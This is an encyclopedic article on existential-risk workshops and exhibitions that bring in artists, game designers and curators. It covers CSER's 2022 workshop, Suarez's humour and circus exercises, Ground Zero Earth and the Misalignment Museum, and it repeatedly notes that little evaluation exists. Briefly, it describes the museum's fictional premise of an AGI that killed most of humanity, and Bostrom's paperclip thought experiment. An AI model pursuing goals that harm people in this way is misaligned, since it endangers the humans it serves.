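# Artists, game designers and curators in existential-risk workshops

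## What a creative workshop on catastrophic risk is

A creative workshop on catastrophic risk is a meeting where people who study threats to civilisation work with creative professionals. The threats include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change, very large volcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence. Since the late 2010s, researchers have invited painters, cartoonists, circus artists, game designers, screenwriters and museum curators. These guests contribute creative framing, which means presenting a risk through a story, image, game, joke, performance or exhibit instead of a report or lecture.

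A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. The overlapping term "existential risk" means a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues told a UK parliamentary committee that key works in the field set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of a tenth of the human population, or at a lower figure of 10 million deaths. The Black Death meets that threshold, but no event in human history counts as an existential catastrophe, because an existential catastrophe allows no meaningful recovery. Experts and non-experts alike therefore can't learn about one from experience and have to rely partly on imagination.

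### The Cambridge workshop of September 2022

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, held a closed workshop of this kind, "Creative communication to address global catastrophic risks", on 8 September 2022. The date comes from CSER's list of events, as the announcement is undated. The hosts were Lara Mani, who studies how to communicate about risk; Pablo Suarez, a game designer at the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre; and Paul Ingram, a specialist in nuclear disarmament.

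CSER announced the guests as professional humourists, game designers, aerial acrobats, museum curators and "thermochromic artists", who work with materials that change colour as they warm or cool. It did not name the guests.

The hosts planned to begin with "unconventional, serious-but-fun activities" to get people thinking and to introduce in-person and online guests who might otherwise never have met. They would then present examples of earlier work, including a set of data sculptures, physical objects whose shapes represented the population that nations had lost to war. The hosts also wanted to discuss the cultural resonance of *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about a nuclear war started by a deranged general, and *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 satire in which politicians and broadcasters dismiss an approaching comet.

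The hosts also proposed to explore how people might experience games alongside system dynamics models of global threats. Games made for a purpose other than entertainment, such as teaching, planning or research, are called serious games. A system dynamics model is a set of equations for how quantities such as food stocks, prices and infections feed back on one another over time. By itself, the model produces graphs. When it is paired with a game, players usually make the decisions that go into the model, wait for the feedback to take effect, and then deal with the results. CSER did not say which games or models the hosts had in mind.

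The day was to include a joint brainstorm that would yield "concrete options" for researchers, humanitarian workers, artists and designers who deal with governments, donors, the media and communities at risk. The hosts described the workshop as one step in a longer effort to build networks of experts, authorities and practitioners and to give them communication materials and ready-made plans for preparedness and response.

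CSER appears to have published no list of options, plans or evaluation from the day. It had no obligation to report on a closed meeting, and participants may well have left with good ideas. That autumn, CSER published the results of another creative project. Beard, Rios Rojas and colleagues (2022) reported in *New Narratives in Global Catastrophic Risk* that two CSER researchers and two scientists from other institutions had trained in creative writing and theatre, and had produced poems, stories, plays, comics and a pitch for a radio programme. The September workshop seems to have left only a statement of intent, which helps explain the purpose of such workshops but provides no evidence of whether they work.

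The hosts cited a track record, writing that playful methods had met with success in rural Zambia, the White House, the Vatican and NASA. *Pablo Suarez, Artist for Impact*, a short biography from the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, lists the same places but claims only that Suarez "has run participatory sessions" there. It is useful to know that White House officials will play a game, but that doesn't show what they took away from it.

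### The centre and the three hosts

The Astronomer Royal Martin Rees, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up CSER in 2012. Its first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, and since 2023 it has been part of the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The centre studies biological, environmental and AI risks, and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

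CSER has grown since the workshop. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, describes a one-year master's degree whose first class, about 30 students from 14 countries, graduated in July 2026. CSER researchers have also worked inside government agencies and joined role-playing exercises with military leaders. Pictures are still part of the centre's work. An illustrator and a CSER researcher made the two that accompany Feder's article, one of which is about defence technologies that both protect and watch people.

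Mani came to CSER from volcanology. For her doctorate she examined how well video games teach people in the Eastern Caribbean about volcanic hazards. According to Lucy Cavendish College, her Cambridge college, she has since worked with partners in the region to evaluate the public warnings during the 2020–2021 eruption of La Soufrière on St Vincent. Her job at CSER is to find out which methods, tools and messages make policymakers, industry and the public more aware of global catastrophic risks. The University of Cambridge's *Dr Lara Mani* lists role-playing games and scenario exercises among the methods she has used. In a talk summarised in CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2022* (2022), she stressed that successful communication depends on evaluation. Indifference therefore probably doesn't explain the missing evaluation of the September workshop.

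Suarez, who died in July 2024 at the age of 53, was an Argentine water engineer with a doctorate in geography. Since 2004 he had worked with the Climate Centre, which helps the Red Cross and Red Crescent prepare for climate-related disasters. The Climate Centre's obituary, *Generous. Kind. Funny. Creative. Loving* (2024), credits him with more than 40 games and traces his methods to a failure in Mozambique, where he could not hold the attention of busy farmers and concluded that climate science "can be confusing and boring". He brought the games, cartoons and acrobatics that he and the Climate Centre had used in humanitarian work to Cambridge. He had developed these methods for floods, droughts and storms, which people remember and expect to see again, and at CSER he applied them to events that nobody has seen.

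Ingram ran the British American Security Information Council, a think tank that works on nuclear weapons, from 2007 to 2019. According to CSER's *Paul Ingram*, he also taught systems approaches at the Open University and on a management programme at Britain's National School of Government, and hosted a weekly talk show on Iranian state television for five years. His experience teaching about systems may help explain why the announcement pairs games with system models.

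### Jokes for a research audience

Suarez had already tried his methods in this field in April, at CSER's three-day conference in Jesus College, Cambridge. The opening day ran from half past nine until six and included three slots, 25 minutes in total, for an icebreaker called "Humour and Existential Risk" (CSER, 2022). The first slot lasted fifteen minutes. It followed a talk by CSER's deputy director, Jess Bland, on why imagined worlds help people withstand real catastrophes, and came just before a lecture called "Foreseeing the End(s) of the World". The other two lasted five minutes each, one before lunch and one before the evening keynote.

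CSER describes the conference as a gathering for scholars and policymakers, and the first day's speakers included a machine-learning researcher, an astronomer and a Swedish marine colonel posted to the UK Ministry of Defence. They are a technical audience, meaning people with expert knowledge of a risk or professional responsibility for it.

CSER had introduced such people to artists' work before. It commissioned cartoons to illustrate the sessions of its previous conference (*Cartoons from our 2020 conference*, 2020), and it keeps the guide to Ground Zero Earth, an earlier art exhibition on existential risk. At the April conference, the artist Tom McLean drew the talks as the speakers gave them. These drawings didn't change the talks, but in the icebreaker Suarez asked the experts, both in the hall and online, to do something themselves.

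CSER did not record what the participants did or what they thought of it. *CCCR 2022* (2022), CSER's blog post on the first day, mentions the exercise in part of one sentence, as a way to introduce participants. Nobody promised that 25 minutes of jokes would change anyone's view of nuclear winter, and it would be unfair to expect that.

The Climate Centre argues that people and organisations fail to prepare for risks because they overlook what is in front of them, and that "humour helps to dissolve denial". This seems right for a ministry that has neglected its flood plan, but less so for people who study human extinction for a living. They may be in denial about other things, but hardly about the danger itself. If humour helps them, it must do so in another way, perhaps by making it easier to admit doubt or to question a senior colleague's favourite scenario.

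On 29 November 2022, the Lloyd's Register Foundation hosted a conference for risk practitioners at the Design Museum in London that included a circus arts session. The organisers reasoned that aerialists and jugglers handle danger every day and are good at it. These performers reduce a risk without removing it, and the remaining risk holds the audience's attention. The organisers did not say whether the session grew out of the Cambridge workshop, though the Climate Centre was a partner in both the event and the method. Suarez later designed a performance for CSER in which researchers and professional artists acted out the complexities of catastrophic risk with their bodies.

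The closest thing to a verdict on these methods comes from the people who used them. In a report on creative approaches to policy, commissioned by the health charity Wellcome, Suarez, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024) wrote that humour and acrobatics had "radically opened up a space" for candour and courage. They also wrote that a proper assessment would need more evaluation. The second statement is safer to rely on, because in the first they were judging their own sessions.

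### Three aims in one announcement

Even if the September workshop had gone as well as its hosts could wish, it would be hard to say what it had changed in the world, because its announcement presents three aims as one.

The workshop is partly meant to reach outsiders. The hosts wanted to help "people and organisations experience the complexity of future risks", and to engage decision makers' emotions as well as their intellect. In a video for *Creativity*, a guide on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, Mani explains how creative communication helps people engage with frightening global risks. If it works, the first change would be in risk perception, meaning how likely, serious, near and worrying a person judges a risk to be. The obstacle is often psychological distance, the sense that an event is far away in time or place, happens to other people, or is unlikely.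 A finance minister may accept every figure in a briefing on giant eruptions and still assume that the next one will happen in another century and another hemisphere. A game in which the minister has to ration grain in the second year without a harvest is meant to reduce that distance.

Yet the announcement opens with a question about how creativity can help "to better understand" the threats, and the warm-up was for "our analytical and creative brainpower". The workshop was meant to change the participants' own thinking. Volcanologists and nuclear analysts already rate the risk as serious, so becoming more worried is no obvious gain for them. An expert who leaves a vivid session more frightened, but with the same picture of how the catastrophe would unfold, has learned nothing. They could instead learn of a causal link they had missed, or find a reason to distrust an assumption in their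 own model.

The remaining aim, a lasting network, closely resembles a strand of *A Science of Global Risk*, the CSER project funded by the Templeton World Charity Foundation on which both Mani and Ingram worked. CSER called that strand "Growing the User Community for the Science of Global Risk" and defined the community as a diverse set of people around the world with a stake in managing such risks. The two are probably linked, but CSER did not name the project in the workshop's announcement.

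Success at one of these aims is no sign of success at another. An exhibition can shake thousands of visitors without changing how the researchers who advised on it think, and a workshop can produce firm friendships among people who understand volcanoes no better than before. The hosts understandably treated the aims as one, since a single good game might move a minister, surprise a modeller and put the two in touch.

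The aims therefore need different evidence. To learn whether a work reaches outsiders, an evaluator can ask the same people the same questions before and after, compare their answers with those of similar people who heard the same facts in a lecture, and check later whether anyone acted. For experts, questions about worry and likelihood are inadequate, and the evaluator has to examine their reasoning: which causes and effects they connect, which estimates they revise and why, and whether colleagues who only read a report on the same material revise theirs too. Even then, a change in the experts' views does not necessarily mean that their views have improved.

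Whether a workshop created a network is better judged over time than by questionnaire. The evidence would be plans, grant applications and papers that participants wrote together a year or more after the workshop and would not have written without it. CSER has one trace of this sort. In CSER's *A note on Pablo Suarez*, his colleagues recalled three years of collaboration and credited him with "teaching us to think and work differently". They were paying tribute to a friend who had just died, so they had no reason to say which of their conclusions about catastrophic risk had changed.

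## The case for artists and curators as carriers of research to the public

The most familiar reason for bringing artists into this field is to reach outsiders. Preventing a catastrophe takes money and political effort, so voters and officials have to care about it before it happens. Researchers usually give them reports full of probabilities, and hardly anyone can picture a one-in-a-thousand chance that everybody dies. Those who do picture it get frightened and often look away. Better evidence solves neither problem, because the intended readers have already stopped reading. Artists and curators hold strangers' attention for a living, so researchers should supply the findings and leave the presentation to them.

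*The art of communicating nuclear risk* (Kutchesfahani and Weis, 2021) applies this argument to nuclear weapons. It was published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that created the Doomsday Clock, and gives the clock as one example of how design can communicate risk. Another is *Amber Waves of Grain*, for which the American artist Barbara Donachy set out 35,000 small clay missiles to show the size of the US nuclear arsenal. The number alone is easy to forget, and a visitor who has walked past the missiles probably has a better idea of what it means.

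One example used to make this case is an inflatable mushroom cloud, three storeys high, by the Mexican artist Pedro Reyes. It conveys no finding, since everyone who sees it knows what it is. Sutton (2022) reports that Reyes aimed to make distant, abstract nuclear risks tangible. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* commissioned the work, which stood in Times Square, New York, from 17 to 24 May 2022. According to the *Bulletin*'s *Amnesia Atómica*, the idea grew out of an incubator run by N Square, a network that works to end the nuclear threat. The *Bulletin* added a two-day fair with information booths and virtual-reality experiences so that people who stopped to look at the cloud could find out more.

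The MacArthur Foundation, a charity that has funded design work on security, wrote that the event "sparked meaningful conversations with the public". It did not say how many conversations there were or what anyone had learned. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, so many passers-by must already have been thinking about nuclear war, and it would have been hard to measure the balloon's effect even with a careful survey.

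Kutchesfahani and Weis also recommend design methods for experts. Weis, who teaches industrial design at the Rhode Island School of Design, ran a 90-minute exercise for senior leaders of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The leaders picked one card from each of three sets, on science and technology, the world order, and human geography, and imagined what would happen if the three trends collided. In one scenario, a shortage of fresh water led a region to build small nuclear reactors faster than agencies could monitor them. The leaders then discussed how they, the laboratory and the country might have seen it coming. The exercise did not involve carrying research to the public. Kutchesfahani and Weis describe such experiments as successful, but the closest thing to a result they report is that the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, liked the exercise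 enough to fund a digital version.

PreventionWeb gives similar advice on climate change and natural hazards, and explains more fully why reports fail. Strong emotions make it hard for people to engage, the data can seem inaccessible, irrelevant or overwhelming, and people end up hopeless and resigned. PreventionWeb recommends investing in skilled creators, such as local musicians, poets and storytellers, and letting them follow their own creative process "in line with guidance from technical partners", who keep the work accurate.

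This division of labour is sensible, but when the most gripping image is misleading, one partner has to give way. It also suits floods better than extinction. PreventionWeb advises creators to look for true stories among the people at risk, and flood survivors have many to tell. For extinction, the artist has to invent the story, and the technical partner has less to check it against.

### Ground Zero Earth

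CSER has worked with a curator mainly on Ground Zero Earth, an exhibition that ran from 15 February to 22 March 2019. It filled three floors of the Alison Richard Building, home of the Cambridge humanities centre where CSER began. Its independent curator, Yasmine Rix, had been going to CSER's talks for three years. In an interview with Weik (2019), who coordinated the building's art programme, Rix recalled that the first was about how to grow food if a nuclear winter or an asteroid impact blocked out the sun.

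Rix had noticed a fashion for exhibitions about artificial intelligence and wanted to approach the subject differently. She picked five artists whose work she knew, looking for research-based practices and avoiding anything "overly fictional and fear mongering". She called the show "a bid to find optimism in the study of catastrophe".

Cambridge Network's *Ground Zero Earth* has the fullest description of the art. David Lisser made archaeological relics of an imagined rise and fall of lab-grown meat in the 21st century. Jillian Mayer's *Slumpies* are colourful fibreglass sculptures that prop people up while they stare at their phones. In Bob Bicknell-Knight's *Life Raft*, made while the price of Bitcoin was rising, tiny 3D-printed blue people climb aboard to escape ordinary money. Olivia Domingos used humour and a clothing label called "Are You Ok Baby" to get strangers thinking about wellbeing,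 and Daniel Sean Kelly imagined other realities built from existing objects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of existential risk CSER used in the exhibition guide, lent a painting from 1989 and two poems.

None of this looks much like the end of the world. That is partly defensible, because CSER (2019) warned visitors in the guide that a fixation on sudden disasters can hide slow, diffuse ones, which some researchers call "boring apocalypses". Still, a visitor who saw a comfortable sculpture for phone users without any accompanying text would have learned little about existential risk. Rix wanted the show to feel like a museum and surrounded the art with wall texts and quotations.

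CSER contributed its research themes, some of the money and several of the speakers. It supported the event from its own workshop fund, according to CSER's *Ground Zero Earth Art Exhibition*. A grant from Arts Council England, the public arts funder, enabled new commissions from three of the artists, according to CSER's *Ground Zero Earth Overview* (2019). At the opening, Lisser and Bicknell-Knight sat on a panel with Lauren Holt, who studied biological risks at CSER, and Beth Singler, a Cambridge researcher on artificial intelligence. Adrian Currie, a philosopher affiliated with CSER, chaired it.

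Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's co-director, described the exhibition as the initiative of Rix, who had secured the Arts Council grant. CSER's researchers had offered ideas throughout, which he said let them take part in something they liked without committing many resources. Art was not an explicit part of CSER's agenda, but it suited the centre's wider aim of getting society to think about existential risk and the long term. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that art probably helps the public, and perhaps scientists and policy experts too, to think about abstract ideas. He could not assess the benefits rigorously, and said that scientists were not especially good at doing so.

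CSER wrote in its overview that art "could turn out to be a critical component of our toolkit for survival". Ó hÉigeartaigh's version is easier to believe. CSER appears to have published no survey of the visitors, so nobody can say how many left with a better understanding of catastrophic risk.

### The Misalignment Museum and the curator's job

Audrey Kim opened the Misalignment Museum in San Francisco in March 2023, about a mile from the headquarters of OpenAI. Kim had become interested in AI safety while working at Cruise, a self-driving car company. According to Mission Local (2023), she curated the show over four months with money from an anonymous donor. Its premise is that an artificial general intelligence, an AI that can learn any task a human can, has killed most of humanity, regretted it, and built the museum as a memorial.

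Unlike an artist, who is responsible for a single work, a curator is responsible for what visitors make of the whole room, and shapes that partly by choosing what goes in it. In 2025 the Exploratorium, a science museum in the same city, put on "Adventures in AI", where visitors could open filing cabinets full of empty folders labelled with data missing from AI models. Axios' *Museum exhibit on AI prompts hard questions* (2025) names bias and the environmental toll as the downsides of AI. Kim chose works about machines that escape human control. Someone who saw only one of these shows would come away with a very different idea of AI's dangers from someone who saw only the other, even if every exhibit in both were accurate.

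Curators also decide what people see first. Visitors to Kim's museum first saw the machine's apology, "Sorry for killing most of humanity", which passers-by could read from the street. Dante's line about abandoning all hope hung over the entrance to the lower floor. Putting the joke before the dread is probably the right order for an audience that might otherwise walk past.

Labels can affect how people experience an artwork. In *Contextualizing Information Enhances the Experience of Environmental Art*, Keller, Sommer and colleagues (2020) showed 123 people an environmental artwork with or without explanatory information. Those given the information found the work more personally meaningful, and people who found it more meaningful also liked it more, took more interest in it and responded more emotionally. A label also has to be relevant. In earlier experiments that Keller and colleagues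 review, nonsensical titles did not make paintings more meaningful.

The study was about environmental art, but it suggests that Rix's wall texts conveyed much of the research to visitors at Ground Zero Earth. This slightly weakens the argument, since a wall text is a very short report. The art may have got people to stop and read it, which would still be valuable. Keller and colleagues also found that the information did not affect people's intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways or their behaviour.

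A curator who is not a researcher still needs help checking claims. Researchers contributed to the Misalignment Museum mainly as distant sources of ideas. Its best-known sculpture, *Paperclip Embrace*, shows two people made of some 15,000 paper clips. It refers to Bostrom's 2003 thought experiment about an AI that pursues its goal of making paper clips by turning everything, including people, into paper clips and paper-clip factories. An artist's statement credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with developing and popularising the idea of misalignment. Neither Mission Local's coverage nor the long CNBC report carried by NBC New York names a researcher who advised Kim or checked the exhibits.

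A researcher might have questioned the museum's plot. On a forum where many readers follow AI risk, a user called Michael posted the museum's 2022 storyboard, in which the AI becomes so smart that it starts to see that killing humans was unethical. One reader objected that this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, the view that a very intelligent system can have almost any goal. Another doubted the thesis but still found the step far-fetched. A visitor could conclude that a dangerous AI will become good if it just gets smarter, and many people who worry about misalignment think the opposite. The story needs someone left to build the museum, but a line of wall text could have addressed the problem.

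### What visitors took away

Kim wanted to reach people both inside and outside the technology industry. In the CNBC interview that NBC New York carried, she said that engineers were already discussing these questions, but not in a form accessible to "nontechnical people". The museum only partly solved this problem. One exhibit was a bathtub full of pasta, a pun on PASTA, an acronym from a 2021 blog post about AI that automates scientific research. The reporter found such references inscrutable to outsiders, but other visitors got the joke, which suggests that they already knew something about the field.

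The visitors Mission Local interviewed included two technology workers and Paul McKellar, who has a master's degree in computer engineering. McKellar thought it was reasonable to be worried about AI, but "hard to be worried, because it's very far away". He had relevant training and was in a museum meant to reduce psychological distance, yet he still felt it. One remark at an opening proves nothing, and McKellar might have felt differently a week later.

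The hundred tickets for the opening sold out within two days, and an investment firm committed $250,000. These suggest interest in the museum but don't show that visitors understood the risk. A reader of Michael's post suggested questioning visitors on their way out to see whether the museum had made them more aware of the risk, but no such survey seems to have appeared. A museum can also keep people's interest after moving away from its original subject. In February 2025 the museum co-hosted a weekend of motion-controlled games for families outside a San Francisco basketball arena, and then closed with new dates still to come, according to Chase Center's *Misalignment Museum* (2025).

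Better visitor studies come from environmental art. Keller and colleagues cite an exhibition in Puerto Rico that combined scientific data with art and corrected visitors' misconceptions about how the island's landscape had changed. This result would be expected if artists and curators can carry research to the public, though the exhibition covered the history of a real place rather than a future nobody has seen.

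For *Does activist art have the capacity to raise awareness in audiences?*, Sommer and Klöckner (2019) gave questionnaires to 874 people at 37 works of climate art during the UN climate talks in Paris in December 2015. They grouped the works by the emotions people reported. The group they named "the awesome solution" produced the strongest emotional and intellectual response, ahead of "the challenging dystopia", "the comforting utopia" and "the mediocre mythology". According to Artnet News' *Can Art Change Minds About Climate Change?*, only three of the 37 works left viewers feeling inspired to act, and the message had to be hopeful.

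Many of the 874 respondents had come across the art by chance, so the study was not limited to people who already cared about the climate. But each person answered only one questionnaire, at the artwork, so Sommer and Klöckner could find out which works people responded to most strongly, but not whether anyone's mind had changed.

If hope also works best in art about extinction, Rix was right to look for optimism, and a mushroom cloud is a doubtful choice. Hope is harder to find on this subject than in climate art, where an artist can show a solar panel. Researchers do not agree on how to solve AI misalignment, so an artist who wants to offer a solution has to choose one first.

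### Artists as illustrators

Critics could object that this arrangement turns artists into illustrators of conclusions that researchers have already reached. Ground Zero Earth gives grounds for the objection, because a show meant to celebrate experts' work is poorly suited to asking whether they are right. CRASSH (2019), the humanities centre that hosted the show, announced that it "celebrates the work of CSER", and in CSER's *Ground Zero Earth* (2019) Rix said that she wanted the audience to be "taken into the minds of the experts".

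One reply is that illustration is a respectable role, as it is for medical illustrators, who draw what anatomists have found. When researchers know something important that the public does not, a faithful and memorable picture serves both. This reply is weaker for existential risk than for anatomy, because so many of the conclusions about existential risk are disputed.

Rix's artists probably weren't illustrating CSER's research, either. Lisser's failed meat industry was not a CSER finding, and CSER was not the artists' only patron, since the Arts Council also gave money. In the guide, CSER called communication "far too narrow" a purpose for art about the future, and asked whether a species that sacrificed billions to save a wealthy few on Mars would be worth caring for. But art that draws less on the research can also convey less of it. Rix's artists were free to depart from the research,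 so the wall texts had to connect their work to it.

Lin, Meyer-Driovínto and colleagues (2024), in *Shared.Futures*, distinguish ordinary science communication, in which scientists hand finished work to a creative team, from "ArtScience", in which artist and scientist develop the work together and the art can influence the science. They describe a project in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in which five professional artists and five academic scientists worked in pairs from April to August 2022. Each participant received $500, and each pair had up to $200 for materials. The organisers matched them by interests and working style and brought everyone together once a month. In August the pairs opened a month-long exhibition at Explora, a science centre and children's museum, with a painting near the water exhibits and a video in the lift.

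Rix had brought established artists to a completed body of research, whereas the Albuquerque pairs started with neither a picture nor a message. The pairs' subjects, such as water, food, energy and land in New Mexico, were also far smaller in scale than the global catastrophic risks CSER studies, although Lin and colleagues write of "existential challenges".

When the organisers asked what the artists and scientists had gained, all of them mentioned connections and new friendships. Several pairs kept working together. Some participants complained that meetings held at the university felt like lectures, and they disagreed about whether there were too many meetings or too few. The answers are believable, but the participants co-authored the paper and were judging their own programme. Their analysis gives no example of an artist changing a scientist's question, method or conclusion, although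 this kind of influence was supposed to set ArtScience apart.

More than 600 people came to the programme's two public events. At the exhibition, visitors wrote wishes for the future on strips of cloth and wove the strips together. The wishes ranged from "sharing resources" to "unicorn kitties". Lin and colleagues left the effect on visitors for later research.

A curator can also answer the objection by exhibiting the experts' disagreements. Justin Shenk, an AI safety researcher, planned a small AI Safety Museum in Berlin for November 2026, with specialists to check its accuracy. Manifund's *Increasing public awareness of AI risks and benefits through in-person, interactive experiences* describes the plan, which includes a wall on where experts diverge and why. At another exhibit, visitors would guess how many years it will take to automate various things, then compare their guesses with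 expert forecasts. Shenk's targets for the pilot include 500 visitors in person and 1,000 "high-value people" online, but none concerns what visitors understand. He could learn something about their understanding by asking them to guess again as they leave.

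## The case for creative work as a way for researchers to think

Another argument for artists and researchers working together is that creative work can help the researchers themselves think. Even specialists have to rely partly on imagination, and those who read the same papers and go to the same conferences may well imagine the same few things. Making a story or a drawing is useful if it helps them picture an event they had not considered, or notice an assumption, even if no outsider ever sees the result.

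The painter Kathryn Brimblecombe-Fox sees painting as a way to investigate existential risk as well as a way to interest the public in it. In April 2018 she was one of about eighty guests at CSER's annual conference in Jesus College, Cambridge, on the challenges of existential risk research. In a workshop on communication, she told the group that she was well informed about the subject but no expert, and that her paintings were meant to make people curious enough to do their own research. In her account of the conference, Brimblecombe-Fox (2018) added something she had not said in the workshop, which was that new ideas about risk come to her while she is thinking about a painting and making it. She therefore writes that painting "offers another investigative methodology".

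For a master's degree at the University of Queensland, she had studied how two Australian artists painted military technology, and she had read up on what drones can do. Someone who paints a drone has to decide where it is, what it can see and who is underneath, details that the writer of a policy paper can leave vague. But she gives no example of an idea that came from a painting. A method of investigation also needs some way to tell good ideas from bad ones, and painting doesn't obviously have one. A painting might suggest a risk that nobody had thought of, but it would take another method to find out whether the risk was real.

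### The proposed mechanisms

Several explanations of how creative work could help experts are in circulation, and all of them are still hypotheses.

One argument for creative work is that it reduces psychological distance. In *From distant catastrophe to present action*, Bland, Sundaram and Avin argue that researchers who weigh a risk against the whole of human existence often fall into extreme generalisation. They say distance also "creates paralysis", because it is hard to justify acting today on a future that feels abstract. An exercise set in a particular town and year makes participants decide who does what. UNGA Guide's *The Science of Engaging Existential Risk* also lists distance among the barriers to engaging with such threats, along with distress, a sense of powerlessness and a poor grasp of accelerating processes. Bland and colleagues present the paralysis as a fact, but they cite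 no study showing that catastrophe researchers reasoned better about a risk after coming to feel closer to it.

Another argument for creative work is that humour lets people name what is absurd. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Creative Policy Dialogues through Serious Fun* (2024), which Suarez and three colleagues wrote for Wellcome, describes three reactions to a good cartoon: "Huh?", "Ha ha" and "A-ha!" The viewer is puzzled, then laughs, then sees the point. An official can laugh at a cartoon of an evacuation plan without insulting whoever wrote it, as calling the plan ridiculous would, and can see who else is laughing.

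Suarez and his colleagues mostly "posit" these effects. Their source for the claim that research shows humour works is a book by the humourist Drew Tarvin, who also led one of the project's sessions. They warn that humour can backfire by dividing a group into insiders and outsiders and making differences in power more obvious. A junior researcher will probably be less candid after a professor jokes at their expense.

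The Climate Centre also thinks that people can learn about interdependence through their bodies. In one exercise, pairs take up positions that neither partner could hold alone. This is meant to let them feel how a system fails at its weak points and why it needs spare capacity. A specialist in food supply already knows this, but may never have felt how little warning there is before a collapse. The analogy is loose, because the partners can see each other and both want to stay up, which is not true of countries that restrict grain exports in a bad year.

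The last of these ideas concerns awe, which the Climate Centre describes as a state of comfort in not knowing. That state would be useful to anyone who studies unprecedented events. The evidence comes from neuroscientists who recorded the brain activity of Cirque du Soleil spectators and found signs of awe and imaginative thought. The spectators were not analysing risks, so the study does not show whether awe helps with that work.

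### The Climate Centre's exercises

Between July and December 2023, the Climate Centre tried out 17 activities in 38 sessions with at least 1,500 participants. The sessions dealt mainly with climate change and mental health, so they are at best indirect evidence about existential risk.

The project began with a four-day gathering of about thirty people, including eight acrobats and three humourists. The others included a policy analyst from the World Bank, an emergency management specialist from NASA's disasters programme, neuroscientists from MIT, and risk managers and scholars from the American Red Cross and the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative. They tried circus arts, including the flying trapeze, and worked out ideas for policy events.

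In one example from the Climate Centre, a juggling session at the gathering led to an insight about uncertainty. The insight came up again when participants made cartoons about complex systems, and one drew a cartoon about juggling uncertainty. It then helped shape an acrobatic show about climate adaptation, which the performers put on a few days later at the Museum of Science in Boston. Suarez and his colleagues do not say what the insight was, and they describe its use only in creative works, not in the forecasts, plans or research where a risk specialist would need it.

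The cartoonathon is one of the more elaborate methods. It takes at least 90 minutes and costs more than £3,000.

1. Participants listen to presentations, talk in a workshop or play a game that brings out absurdities in a policy. Online, they can type in complaints and visual metaphors.
2. Professional cartoonists sketch rough ideas while this is going on.
3. The participants look at the sketches and suggest improvements.
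4. The cartoonists finish the drawings, which everyone may then use.

The third step is the most likely to make an expert think, because a hydrologist correcting a sketch of a failed flood warning has to say exactly where the warning would fail, and a colleague may disagree. The Climate Centre ran the method online seven times in August and September 2023, during regional discussions of climate and mental health, and once for a European Investment Bank conference.

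The cartoonists Hameed Khan and Eugenia Rojo based cardboard theatre on *kamishibai*, a Japanese form of storytelling with illustrated boards. After a 20-minute introduction, groups of three to five people get 50 minutes to invent an absurd story and draw it on three cardboard panels. They practise for half an hour, revise for half an hour and perform for the other groups. The session ends with a 20-minute debriefing, a guided discussion in which people say what they noticed. With only three panels, a group has to agree on what causes what, which would be a useful discipline for people used to writing long documents.

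Jacob Skeffington, a former Cirque du Soleil acrobat, developed the juggling exercise. He first explains how juggling relates to the topic. Participants start with one ball and add more as they get used to it, then pass two, four and six balls between partners. They can play different people or institutions. The facilitator then disrupts the juggling with a "marauder" who slaps balls to the ground, a "thief" who steals them, blindfolds for some players, or a fan that blows across the room. The players learn how one failure leads to the next, and which of them had been relying on a partner they couldn't see.

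The Australian circus company Gravity & Other Myths designed the falling exercise for people who work on anticipatory action, which means sending help before a forecast disaster arrives. One person stands inside a circle of about ten others and tips in any direction, and the others gently set them upright. Then everyone walks around the room. At any moment someone may stop, raise a hand, call "Falling", wait a few seconds and topple slowly backwards. The others have to reach that person in time to catch them and lower them to the floor. The exercise suits anticipatory action because participants get a warning and a few seconds to act on it, but many global catastrophic risks may not come with a clear warning.

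In September 2023 the Climate Centre brought humour and acrobatics to experts in catastrophic risk in Cambridge. Its report includes a photograph from a CSER workshop of one of the report's authors holding up a researcher on nuclear weapons policy, who "exudes joy", but it doesn't include anything the researcher concluded about nuclear weapons.

The clearest report of candour comes from the World Bank, where staff spent 90 minutes making cartoons about climate and mental health with professional humourists. According to the Climate Centre, they were surprisingly comfortable with subjects that are often taboo, and came up with concrete ideas for how a large development organisation could do better. The theory of humour predicts this. Still, the staff had chosen to come to a session on mental health, and a good facilitator might have got them talking without cartoons. Surveys at six of the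 sessions found that people felt less bored, less anxious and more awed afterwards, but those are changes in mood.

The circus session at the Design Museum in November 2022, part of the international event series Understanding Risk, was an earlier attempt to change how professionals think. The Lloyd's Register Foundation announced a mixture of performance, safe audience participation and expert discussion, meant "to challenge how attendees perceive, understand, and address risk". Attendees would also develop ideas for communicating with others. Circus artists probably have something to teach about risk, but they learned it by rehearsing and falling into nets, and people who study extinction can't learn that way.

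### Researchers who write fiction

In the 2022 New Narratives fellowship, researchers made the creative work themselves. SJ Beard and Clarissa Rios Rojas of CSER worked with Lorena Escudero of Cambridge's radiology department and Xiaolei Zhang of the European Bioinformatics Institute. They presented early pieces that October at a meeting on science and policy for catastrophic risk.

The pieces that Beard and colleagues published vary considerably in their relevance to risk. In Escudero's story, climate change has wiped out the tea plant, and scientists who have brought it back don't yet know what would happen if they brewed it. Zhang writes about a vaccine designer at Moderna who can't return to work because a US visa officer objects to a Chinese university on the designer's CV. The story doesn't mention a pandemic, but a specialist in pandemic preparedness could learn from it that vaccine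 supply depends partly on visa officers. A biologist's model could easily leave out that causal link, which Zhang presumably knew about before writing the story.

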